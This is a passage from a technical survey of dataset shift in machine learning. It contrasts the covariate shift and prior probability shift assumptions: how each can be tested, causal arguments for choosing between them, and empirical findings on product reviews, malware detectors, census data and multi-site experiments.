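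$$q(x,y)=q(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

which has exactly those features and satisfies covariate shift. Any share of high scores from 0% to 100% would fit.

Under prior probability shift, the target distribution must be a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions, as *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) notes. The share of high scores must therefore lie between 20%, if everyone is healthy, and 90%, if everyone is ill. If the laboratory found 95%, the confusion matrix method would give an illness rate of 107%. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, point out that such an estimate can mean either that the assumption is false or that the sample is small. Finding 19 high scores among 20 people would not show that the assumption is false, but a share of 95% among 1,000 people would be strong evidence against it, because it is more than five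 standard errors above the 90% limit.

More detailed features make this check stronger. Suppose the laboratory divides the high scores into raised and very high, as in the earlier three-level example, and finds 45% low, 25% raised and 30% very high. In the source, 10% of ill people and 80% of healthy people score low, so 45% low scores imply that half the region is ill. At that rate, only 23% of scores should be very high. An illness rate of 66% would explain the very high scores, but not the low ones. No single rate fits all three shares, so prior probability shift is false for the three-level score, even though the two-level scores were consistent with it.

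Reducing the features to a classifier's predictions discards most of this evidence. The predictions give no more equations than there are unknown class priors, so only an impossible solution, such as a negative prior, can refute the assumption of prior probability shift.

Data alone can sometimes rule out prior probability shift, so Tasche's 2023 claim that it is "impossible to distinguish" the two shifts this way is too strong. Data can never rule out covariate shift, but if a target with many feature values satisfied all the surplus equations for its class priors, covariate shift could explain this only as a coincidence. A two-valued score offers no such evidence, because most shares of high scores fit both assumptions.

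*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), a survey of how machine learning systems might cause accidents, calls the covariate shift assumption "very strong" and "untestable", and warns that it could lead to silent failures. It describes alternatives such as a fixed P(X | Y) as "typically more testable". Both claims about testability are correct when there are no target labels. But the paper's reason, that the alternatives "do not only involve the unobserved variable y", doesn't explain the difference, because P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) both involve features and labels. Prior probability shift is more testable because the distribution of target features must be a mixture of the known distributions P(X | Y). With some target labels, covariate shift is testable too.

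Many tests for "label shift" don't test whether P(X | Y) is fixed. The test that Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) assumes that it is, and compares a classifier's outputs on source and target data to detect a change in the class priors. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains the logic for tests that run as data arrive. If P(X | Y) is fixed, a change in P(X) must come from a change in P(Y). If P(X) is fixed instead, any departure from the original distribution must come from P(Y | X). The user has to supply the assumption in both cases. In *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018), Vaz, Izbicki and Stern do offer a test of a weaker form of the assumption that P(X | Y) is fixed, which is enough for their estimator of the class priors.

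### The argument from causes

When the data aren't enough to tell which assumption holds, people usually ask whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) makes the case for this approach most explicitly. It treats P(effect | cause) as a mechanism that turns causes into effects, and assumes that this mechanism is independent of how common each cause is. A change in the causes is then no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

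In causal prediction, the features cause the label, so P(Y | X) describes the mechanism and a change in the features should produce covariate shift. "On Causal and Anticausal Learning" (2012) gives the example of predicting how cells splice genetic messages, where two species have different genomes but may have much the same splicing machinery. In anticausal prediction, the label causes the features, so P(X | Y) describes the mechanism and a change in the label should produce prior probability shift. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. Storkey made the same distinction in 2009 with examples about smoking and spam.

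An earlier version of the argument comes from a dispute about ROC curves, which plot a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. Many researchers valued these curves because they stay the same when class proportions change. Webb and Ting objected that this holds only if P(X | Y) stays fixed, which they thought unlikely. In their example, a golfer plays only when the weather is pleasant and the day is free.

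For example, suppose that half of all days are pleasant and the golfer is free on half of all days, regardless of the weather. A classifier that predicts golf on every pleasant day is wrong on one third of the days without golf. If the weather improves until 80% of days are pleasant, the classifier is wrong on two thirds of the days without golf. Its false positive rate has doubled, even though the golfer still plays whenever the day is pleasant and they are free.

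Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this for problems where the features cause the label, but argued that in many real problems the label causes the features. When an infection spreads, more people have fever and coughs, but the infection produces the same symptoms as before unless the organism mutates. As the heating elements in a factory age, more fluorescent tubes come out with an uneven coating, but the defective tubes look the same as before.

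The argument is weaker for prior probability shift than for covariate shift. In causal prediction, the unlabelled data show directly that the causes have changed, but in anticausal prediction they show only that the effects have changed, which could be due to a change in either P(Y) or P(X | Y). Even if we know that a disease causes high blood test scores, a rise in those scores might come from more illness or from a new batch of chemicals in the laboratory. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore first work out which of the two has changed. This requires further assumptions, for instance about how noise enters the effect.

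The independence assumption makes a testable prediction. It implies that P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X) in causal prediction, so extra unlabelled cases from the same population shouldn't improve a classifier, though they might in anticausal prediction. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this in results from three earlier studies. But those results concern learning within one population, so they can't show that a mechanism is the same in two hospitals. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) says the work began with the intuition that causal mechanisms should stay fixed, but many classifiers turned out to predict causes from effects.

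### Fraud and diagnosis

People can disagree about the causal direction of the same kind of problem. Moreno-Torres and colleagues took their causal classification from Fawcett and Flach, and gave credit card fraud as a typical case where the features cause the label, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Fawcett and Flach had put mobile phone fraud in the opposite category, because they saw fraudsters and legitimate users as two populations, each producing its own pattern of calls.

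The choice matters to a bank that sees twice as many suspicious transactions as last year. Each one is as likely to be fraudulent as before under covariate shift, but more likely to be under prior probability shift. Fawcett and Flach's view, which favors prior probability shift here, seems more natural, since a transaction is fraudulent because of who made it, not how it looks. But they also warn that fraudsters may belong to several groups with different habits. If one group grows faster than the others, P(X | Y) changes even though Y causes X.

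Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that in medical diagnosis the label usually causes the features, because diseases cause symptoms. But doctors also ask about risk factors, which cause diseases. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, study problems with both kinds of feature. In their model, the population affects the risk factors, the risk factors affect the disease, and the disease affects the symptoms. The posterior is then

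$$P(y\mid x_C,x_E)=\frac{P(y\mid x_C)\,P(x_E\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid x_C)\,P(x_E\mid y')},$$

where $x_C$ stands for the causes and $x_E$ for the effects. Both factors on the right are mechanisms that don't depend on the population, so covariate shift holds although some of the features are symptoms.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers, and 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people have a cough, whether or not they smoke. 20% of people smoke in the source population, and 40% smoke in the target population.

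| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| P(ill) | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| P(cough given ill) | 80% | 80% |
| P(ill given cough) | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| P(ill given cough and smoking) | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| P(ill given cough and no smoking) | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The difference between the two populations is prior probability shift if the doctor records only coughs, and covariate shift if the doctor also records smoking. The populations and the causes of the disease are the same in both cases, so we can't use causal direction to decide which assumption holds until we know which features the model uses.

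### Selection and common causes

The causal argument also assumes that the populations themselves differ. If the difference comes from data collection instead, the causal direction may be irrelevant. For example, a case-control study of the disease above might recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people. Smoking causes the disease, so by the rule we would expect covariate shift. But the researchers selected people by diagnosis, so the result is prior probability shift. Smokers make up the same share of ill people in the study as in the population, but 79% of smokers in the study are ill, compared with 10% in the population.

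Conversely, illness causes high blood test scores, but a hospital that discards half of its low scorers' files creates covariate shift. Von Kügelgen and colleagues distinguish this kind of selection from an outside influence on the features. If polluted air makes healthy people cough, a cough becomes weaker evidence of illness, and the covariate shift assumption fails. If a clinic keeps more records of people who cough, the probability of illness stays the same among people who cough and among those who don't.

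Damke and Hüllermeier describe a similar problem in social networks, where a researcher wants to estimate the share of users who hold some opinion but has labels only for users in one part of the network. Methods for estimating class proportions usually assume prior probability shift. But sampling one neighbourhood selects users by their position, so Damke and Hüllermeier argue for assuming covariate shift instead, and weight the labelled users to resemble the target population before computing the confusion matrix. This reasoning requires the user's position to count as a feature. If the only recorded features are age and sex, neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

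Schölkopf and colleagues also assume that features and label have no unobserved common cause. Suppose 10% of younger people are ill and 20% score high on a test, while 40% of older people are ill and 60% score high. Within each age group, illness and score are unrelated. If the source is 80% younger people and the target is 80% older people, P(ill | high) rises from 23% to 38% and P(high | ill) rises from 40% to 58%. Neither assumption holds when the score is the only feature, but covariate shift holds when age is also a feature.

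### Whether the definitions should mention causes

These cases bear on whether the definitions should include causal direction. Moreno-Torres and colleagues include it in theirs, while Tasche leaves it out. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) also leaves it out of the formal conditions, but still ties the causal interpretation of each shift to the matching causal direction.

The hospital that discards low scorers' files illustrates the problem with the causal restriction. Illness causes the score, so the 2012 definitions rule out covariate shift. They also rule out prior probability shift, because both P(Y) and P(X | Y) have changed. The shift is therefore one that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve, yet giving each remaining low scorer twice the weight of a high scorer solves it exactly. The corrections depend only on which probabilities stay the same.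 Causal knowledge can be a good reason to expect them to stay the same, but it is more useful as evidence for an assumption than as part of its definition.

### What a few target labels add

A few labels from the target can do more to show which assumption holds than any amount of unlabelled data. In the second region, 53% of high scorers are ill under covariate shift and 82% under prior probability shift. Suppose doctors diagnose 20 high scorers chosen at random, and conclude that prior probability shift holds if at least 14 are ill. They would be wrong 9% of the time if covariate shift were true, and 6% if prior probability shift were. But this comparison relies on one of the two assumptions being true.

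To test each assumption separately, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, developed a method called DetectShift. It needs labelled cases from both the source and the target, and tests five hypotheses: that P(X, Y), P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) are each the same in both. It measures every difference by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the target. The total then splits in two ways, just as the joint distribution does:

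$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y}=\mathrm{KL}_{X}+\mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X}=\mathrm{KL}_{Y}+\mathrm{KL}_{X\mid Y}.$$

For the second region, the two assumptions give the following values.

| If the truth is | X, Y | X | Y given X | Y | X given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Prior probability shift | 0.223 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.223 | 0 |

The value for X is the same in both rows, and it is the only one that the laboratory can estimate without diagnoses.

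Maia Polo and colleagues estimate these values with the classifier method for importance weights. They tag each case as source or target, hold out a test set, and train three classifiers to predict the tag: one from the features and label together, one from the features alone, and one from the label alone. If the label has only a few classes, simple counts can replace the third classifier. For each classifier, they average the logarithm of the estimated ratio of target to source probability over the target cases in the test set. They then subtract the features-only and label-only averages separately from the joint average to get the values for the two conditionals. The paper's printed formula uses the probability that a case comes from the target where it should use the odds. For the earlier pool of 3,000 blood test scores, it would give high scorers a ratio of 0.89 instead of 1.62.

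An estimate above zero may be due to chance, so the test simulates many data sets in which the hypothesis is true and rejects the hypothesis if few of them give an estimate as large as the one from the real data.

| Hypothesis | How to simulate the data | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same P(X, Y), P(X) or P(Y) | Shuffle the tags among all test cases | Never above the chosen level |
| Same P(X given Y) | Shuffle the tags within each class | Never above the chosen level |
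| Same P(Y given X) | Keep the target features and draw new labels from an estimated posterior | Only approximately controlled |

Testing P(X | Y) this way requires a label with only a few values, so that each class has many cases whose tags can be swapped. The same method would work for P(Y | X) if the only feature were a high or low score. With continuous features, no two cases match exactly, so the test has to use an estimated posterior. The guarantee then allows the false alarm rate to exceed its chosen level by up to the total variation distance between the estimated and true joint distributions of all the target test labels. This distance can be large even if the estimate is good. If the true probability is 0.53 for each of 1,000 cases and the estimate is 0.50, the distance is about 0.66, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful, although the actual false alarm rate may be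 much lower.

No other test can avoid this problem completely. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that, for continuous features, a test of equal P(Y | X) that controls false alarms for all distributions has no power to detect any real difference. A single posterior that changes very rapidly with X could explain why cases with nearly the same features have different labels in the source and target. A useful test must rule out such posteriors, for example by assuming that P(Y | X) is smooth. So covariate shift remains the harder assumption to test even when target labels are available, at least for a problem with continuous features and a few classes.

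Tests of covariate shift are also fairly new. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) remarks that few works had formally checked this widely used assumption. Ordinary tests of whether two samples have the same distribution can't check it, because the joint distributions differ under covariate shift. Hu and Lei proposed a test based on weighted ranks in *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020). If the test finds no difference, they conclude only that covariate shift methods "may be plausible". *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) notes that Hu and Lei's statistic also measures how far the posteriors differ on average, but that errors in the quantities it depends on can distort the false alarm rate.

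More recent work also measures the change in P(Y | X). The 2026 measure from Chen and Xia allows for noisy labels and hidden common causes, which earlier theories excluded by treating the label as a fixed function of the features. But the measure can be above zero even when covariate shift holds exactly, as in the blood test, so it can't be used to check that assumption.

### What the tests found

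In simulations with 2,500 training and 2,500 test cases from each distribution, DetectShift raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended, and detected large shifts almost every time. It also detected changes in the conditional distributions more often than rival methods did. But in that comparison, Maia Polo and colleagues gave the tests of P(Y | X) the true posterior, so the results don't show how much worse the tests would perform with an estimated posterior.

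Another experiment created prior probability shift in two sets of photographs and one set of product reviews by changing only the class proportions. Except when the change was very small, DetectShift correctly found differences in every distribution but P(X | Y). The rival methods missed the change in P(Y | X).

Another experiment used two handwritten-digit datasets, MNIST and USPS. The source contained only MNIST images, and the share of USPS images in the target rose in steps to 50%. The tests detected changes in P(X) and P(X | Y), but not in P(Y) or P(Y | X). Maia Polo and colleagues therefore corrected for covariate shift, and a logistic regression with importance weights predicted the target digits better than one without.

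This result goes against the causal rule, since Schölkopf and colleagues use digit recognition as an example of anticausal prediction. The class proportions were similar in both collections, but the digits looked different, so the mechanism, P(X | Y), had changed and its input, P(Y), had not. P(Y | X) could still stay nearly fixed because an image almost determines its digit.

The failure to find a change in P(Y | X) is weaker evidence than it seems, because each test set had only about 310 images per distribution and the posterior was estimated from labelled images from both distributions. Where the two distributions have no similar images, such an estimate fits the labels of whichever one is present, so the test cannot detect a change.

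The last data set covers a million Brazilian borrowers from August 2019 to May 2020. The features describe their past use of credit, and the label is whether they will fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. P(X) and P(X | Y) moved steadily away from their starting points, which counts against prior probability shift. From February 2020, as the pandemic reached the months that the labels cover, the gap between the total divergence and the divergence in P(X) widened. That gap is the change in P(Y | X), so the covariate shift assumption was failing too. Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that banks caused this by cutting interest rates and giving customers longer to pay.

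## How the assumptions fare in experiments and real data

Resampling a labelled data set on the features alone makes the covariate shift assumption true, and resampling it on the label alone makes the prior probability shift assumption true. Either assumption may fail between two real hospitals or two different years. We can therefore use resampled data to measure how much damage a wrong assumption does, but we need natural data to learn how often each assumption is wrong.

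### Six estimators on product reviews

González and colleagues tested the same six estimators of class proportions under several kinds of shift. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, leaving out very short reviews and those that no reader had marked as useful. In most experiments, they counted reviews with four or five stars as positive and those with one or two as negative, and dropped those with three. Each estimator used a logistic regression trained on the words of 5,000 reviews, and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They drew 50 samples for every setting and repeated each experiment ten times with new training sets.

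Three of the estimators are familiar: the plain count of predictions, the confusion matrix method and the EM algorithm. A fourth averages the classifier's posteriors over the target, which is the right calculation under covariate shift. The fifth is the confusion matrix method with average probabilities in place of counts. The last, DyS, finds the mixture of the two classes' score histograms that best matches the histogram of target scores.

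To create prior probability shift, the researchers varied the share of positive reviews by sampling at random within each class. To create covariate shift, they varied the proportion of books and kept the positive share the same in both product categories. A review's words usually reveal its product category, so sampling by category is close to selection on the features. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. In the covariate shift rows, half of the reviews are positive in both training and target. For changes of 50 or 80 points, the figures average the two directions.

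| Change from training to target | Plain count | Confusion matrix | Average posterior | Confusion matrix with probabilities | DyS | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share changes by 50 points | 16.7 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Positive share changes by 80 points | 35.5 | 8.5 | 35.2 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Share of books changes by 50 points | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| All books to all electronics | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
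| All electronics to all books | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |

The EM algorithm was the most accurate method under prior probability shift and the least accurate after a complete change from electronics to books. It assumes that any change in the words comes from a change in the positive share, so it treats the vocabulary of book reviews as evidence about how many are positive. Averaging the posteriors was the best method in all three covariate shift rows. Its error of 6.5 points in the last row probably reflects poor overlap, since reviews of electronics contain few of the words used to praise a novel. In these three rows, though, simply assuming that the positive share was still one half would have given no error.

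The confusion matrix method occasionally made very large errors when only 2% or 98% of the training reviews were positive. The method subtracts the false positive rate from the true positive rate, and in 46 of its 100 worst cases the two differed by less than 0.05.

González and colleagues also changed the share of book reviews and the share of positive reviews together, which they called "mixed" covariate shift. When 50% of the training reviews and 75% of the target reviews were positive, and the share of book reviews changed by 50 points, averaging the posteriors was off by 11.1 points and the EM algorithm by 2.7. They concluded that one should average posteriors only if the class shares are unlikely to change much.

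This conclusion doesn't follow, because the mixed setting isn't covariate shift. Its positive share was changed by sampling within each class, which also changes P(Y | X). For example, if half of the reviews with some lukewarm wording were positive in training, three quarters of them are positive in the target. Averaging the source posteriors failed because it relies on P(Y | X) staying fixed. Under covariate shift, the method still works even when the class shares change a great deal, as in the blood test example, where the share of ill people rises from 20% to 30.5%.

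In another experiment, only the number of positive book reviews changed. This changed the mix of products within the positive class, which violates prior probability shift, and the four methods that rely on that assumption became less accurate. The plain count and the average posterior did better than under prior probability shift, but only by luck. Both still overestimated positive reviews when these became rarer, but most of the remaining ones were about electronics, which the classifier more often mistook for negative, so the two errors partly cancelled.

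Finally, they created concept shift by changing the number of stars that made a review positive, with equal numbers of reviews for each rating. Suppose three stars are enough in the training data but four are needed in the target data. The true positive share falls from 60% to 40% while the distribution of words stays the same, so an estimator that was right before the change must now be 20 points too high. All six methods failed, and their errors grew with the difference between the two thresholds.

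### Malware detectors

In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues argued that researchers had overstated how well their programs detect Android malware. Many tests contained an unrealistic share of malware, and in many the detector had trained on apps newer than some in the test. Pendlebury and colleagues tested published detectors on 129,000 apps from three years and confirmed that the earlier results were biased.

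If researchers draw the apps in each class at random, a test set with too much malware has a prior probability shift. Training on apps newer than those in the test set is a different problem because it hides changes in the malware itself, which can alter P(X | Y).

More recent measurements let us separate the two effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, found that a neural network called DeepDrebin was 99.23% accurate on Android apps from 2017. They then built test sets with half the apps from the original data and half from a shifted distribution. If the network was still 99.23% accurate on the original half, we can calculate its accuracy on the shifted half.

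| Shifted half of the test set | Accuracy on whole set | Implied accuracy on shifted half |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled to 80% malware | 97.84% | 96.5% |
| Apps from 2018 | 96.33% | 93.4% |
| Apps from 2019 | 96.36% | 93.5% |
| Drebin, another collection of apps | 84.48% | 69.7% |
| Apps altered to fool the detector | 57.28% | 15.3% |

Resampling leaves the error rate within each class unchanged, so the original and resampled accuracies give two equations for the two error rates. If 10% of the original apps were malware, for example, the detector misses 4.3% of malware and raises a false alarm for 0.37% of harmless apps. If only 1% were malware, the detector would miss almost the same percentage of malware.

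With these error rates, precision, the proportion of flagged apps that really are malware, depends on how common malware is. It would be 99.6% in a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, 96.6% if 10% of apps were malware, and only 72% if 1% were. A researcher who tests on half malware could therefore report almost no false alarms among the flagged apps, while an app store with 1% malware would find that more than a quarter of the apps it flagged were harmless. The detector's error rates are the same in both settings, so anyone who knows the realistic share of malware can correct the precision without a new test.

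A change in the share of malware can't by itself explain the results for later years. Even if every app were malware, the detector would still be right about 95.7% of the time, but its implied accuracy on the apps from 2018 and 2019 was below 94%. The apps within at least one class must have changed, so the assumption behind prior probability shift doesn't hold.

Zhang and colleagues classify the change over time as covariate shift, but the fall in accuracy doesn't show that P(Y | X) stayed fixed. An app's complete program may determine whether it is malicious, but the 10,000 yes-or-no features this detector uses may not. If malware writers learn to imitate harmless apps on those features, apps with the same feature values will be malware more often than before.

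Changing the proportions of labels had mixed effects on the other datasets. Accuracy rose slightly on handwritten digits, from 98.68% to 98.97%, and on film reviews, from 87.57% to 88.02%. But a network that predicts steering angles from road images did worse when sharp turns became more common. Its score, one minus the root mean squared error, fell from 98.41% to 95.85%. Corrupting the images with noise, blur and similar damage lowered the score only to 97.19%.

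### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Someone with a modest number of target labels can measure how much of a classifier's lost accuracy comes from each kind of change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the source and target only at feature values that are reasonably common in both. They define a shared distribution of features,

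$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

and write $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the classifier's error rate at x in the source and in the target. The total change in error then has three parts:

$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+E_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The outer two terms come from the change in P(X). They are large if the target has more cases that are hard for the classifier, including cases that are rare in the source. The middle term comes from the change in P(Y | X). One can estimate the averages over s using weights from the classifier method described earlier. These weights never become extreme, because s is small wherever either the source or the target distribution is small.

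The two possible explanations for the second region imply the following percentage-point changes for the blood test and the rule that calls high scorers ill.

| If the truth is | Source to shared features | Change in P(Y given X) | Shared to target features | Total change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | +4.4 | 0 | +4.8 | +9.2 |
| Prior probability shift | +4.4 | −8.2 | +0.8 | −3.0 |

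A large middle term is evidence against covariate shift but not against prior probability shift, which also changes P(Y | X). Cai and colleagues point out that the label can replace the features in the same formula. The middle term then measures the effect of a change in P(X | Y), so it would be zero under prior probability shift.

The first tests of the method used shifts whose cause was known. A model that predicted employment from census data, without using education, was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y | X). People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and with education added to the features, a model trained in West Virginia was right for 70% of people in Maryland.

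Two other models were trained on data with too many young people. The first model's data contained nobody over 25, and its accuracy on the general population was 66%. Weighting could not have corrected this, but training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. The second model's data included older people, but too few, and its accuracy was 69%. Weighting the same data raised accuracy to 80%. The method correctly attributed both drops in accuracy to the features.

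It also helped explain why DANN, which aligns source and target representations, did no better than ordinary training on satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. Aligning the representations reduced the loss from changes in their distribution but increased the loss from changes in the probability of each label given the representation.

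### Natural shifts in census and traffic data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to natural shifts between cities, years and American states. They used three data sets from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and two on traffic. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of source and target, and in 87.2% of these the change in P(Y | X) accounted for over half of the fall.

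The table shows the main examples, all for a widely used method based on decision trees. Only the last example comes from resampling. Its cases are all from California, with 80% of the source cases drawn from the younger group and 80% of the target cases from the older group.

| Prediction task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
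| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Every shift between places badly violated the covariate shift assumption, while the change over seven years came much closer to satisfying it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is missing features, such as local economic conditions. Their results for the shift from California to Puerto Rico support this, since adding a feature for how well people speak English reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

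Liu and colleagues' figure of 87.2% covers only pairs with a large fall in accuracy, so it doesn't measure how often covariate shift fails across all natural shifts. Pairs in which only the features change may be left out, because a flexible model may lose little accuracy on them. In five older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, such as white men with non-white women, a model trained on one group did nearly as well on the second group as a model trained on the second group itself. The figure also doesn't measure how often prior probability shift holds, since a change in the share of people with high incomes would count as a change in P(Y | X).

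The type of shift also affects how to choose a model. Liu and colleagues trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and compared their accuracies on the source and the target. For the resampled shift in age, a linear fit on source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy, so the best model on the source was likely to do well on the target. The fit explained only 19% for the move from California to Puerto Rico and 4% for traffic accidents.

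They expect images and text to behave differently from tabular data. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the photograph contains most of what determines the label, and P(Y | X) can change less.

Researchers have since looked for ways to supply the information that tables lack. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 natural shifts between places in the three census data sets. Its method uses a language model to turn each row into a list of numbers that reflects what the features mean, and can add general information about the place.

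Large models for tables are now trained on data with artificial shifts. In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one on synthetic data sets, half of which could mix cases from up to four related environments. Some environments differed by prior probability shift and others by covariate shift. The model had the best average rank on all six collections of classification tasks and all five collections of regression tasks. These ranks don't measure performance under each type of shift separately, so a model could rank well and still perform poorly under one of the shifts.

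### Experiments repeated at many sites

Differences between sites can also remain after researchers adjust for the features, even when the sites run the same experiment. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined two projects in which laboratories repeated experiments from psychology and other social sciences. The projects provided 680 studies at 65 sites, with details such as participants' age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

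For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, they treated one as the source and the other as the target, and hid the target's outcomes. They used two standard methods to adjust the source result for differences between the participants, and calculated an interval that should contain the target's result 95% of the time if covariate shift held. The intervals contained it less than 95% of the time. In some cases the intervals did worse than ones that assumed no shift, because the adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates were not reliably closer to the target's result either.

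Jin and colleagues also cite an evaluation of welfare-to-work programmes by Lu and colleagues (2023), in which differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. An earlier study by Kern and colleagues (2016) was more encouraging because its adjusted estimates were right on average across sites, although errors that cancel on average can still be large at individual sites.

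To find out how large the unexplained part is, Jin and colleagues split the difference between two sites. Let φ be a quantity, calculated for each participant, whose average is the effect of the treatment, and let $\varphi_P(x)$ be its average among source participants with features x. Then

$$E_Q[\varphi]-E_P[\varphi]=\big(E_Q[\varphi_P(X)]-E_P[\varphi_P(X)]\big)+E_Q[\varphi-\varphi_P(X)].$$

Adjusting for the features can remove the term in large brackets. The last term is zero under covariate shift.

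They then measured both kinds of shift in standard deviations. For the conditional shift, they divided the last term by the standard deviation of φ − φ_P(X) in the source. For the feature shift, they divided the difference in each feature's mean by that feature's standard deviation and combined the ratios into a typical value. On this scale, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the feature shift, although it accounted for most of the difference in results.

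Both findings can be true because the features explain so little of the variance in φ. Suppose they explain 1% of it. If the features shift by 0.3 standard deviations, the average of φ changes by only 0.03 of its standard deviation. A shift half as large in everything else that affects φ changes the average by about 0.15 standard deviations.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random influences make some kinds of people slightly more common at one site and others slightly less. Each feature then shifts by a similar number of standard deviations. But some of the variation in φ comes from who happened to receive the treatment, which the experimenters control, so the conditional part shifts less.

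Instead of assuming covariate shift, researchers can therefore measure the shift in the features and assume that the conditional shift is no larger. In the two projects, intervals based on this assumption contained the target results about as often as they should, and were much shorter than intervals that allowed for the worst possible conditional shift. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold if recruitment changes systematically, for instance if one site recruits students and another only middle-aged people.

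### Detecting each kind of shift

Tests for any kind of shift also perform differently depending on which distribution changes. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared such tests on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the comparison. One of its tests compares the distribution of each pixel separately, another compares random combinations of pixels, and a third, the kernel test, compares the images as a whole.

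In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in one class created prior probability shift. With 1,000 target images, the kernel test detected this shift in 60% of comparisons on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. The other two tests detected it in at most 27% on MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10. When the images were also rotated, moved or enlarged, all three tests detected the shift every time on MNIST and about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10.

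Small changes designed to fool a classifier were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, the kernel test detected them in one of 15 comparisons (7%), about the rate expected from false alarms. The other two tests never detected them.

Removing a class changes P(X) as well as P(Y), although Pullu and colleagues say it doesn't change P(X) directly. If P(X) had stayed the same, the tests could not have detected anything. The change is hard to detect because it is small. Even if every image of one digit disappears, only about a tenth of the original images are missing, whereas noise can affect every image. The pixel test needed only 50 images to detect noise that affected all of them, but 10,000 to detect noise that affected a tenth. The results therefore don't show that prior probability shift is harder to detect than a covariate shift of the same size.

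They also used 20 artificial data streams in which P(Y | X) changed and P(X) stayed fixed. Tests that compared one feature at a time generally detected no change, as expected. The kernel tests detected the change in every stream, but they used the labels. Even with the labels, the test that compared each variable separately missed the change in two of the five types of stream, because only the relationship between the features and the label had changed.

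Even with access to labels, tests could not reliably detect a very small change in P(Y | X). Pullu and colleagues added artificial labels to 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol, then changed the rule that determined the labels. When the change reversed between 5% and 10% of the labels, their best test detected it in 80.4% of the affected blocks of data, with false alarms in 3.2% of the others. When it reversed fewer than 0.6%, no test could reliably tell affected blocks from unaffected ones. The new rule also made positive labels about twice as common, so some of the detections may have been due to the change in P(Y) rather than the change in P(Y | X).

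## Weaker assumptions that include both cases

P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) may both change between real populations. Several weaker assumptions allow restricted changes in both, but each additional kind of change they allow adds unknowns that unlabelled target data may not determine.

### A weight with two factors

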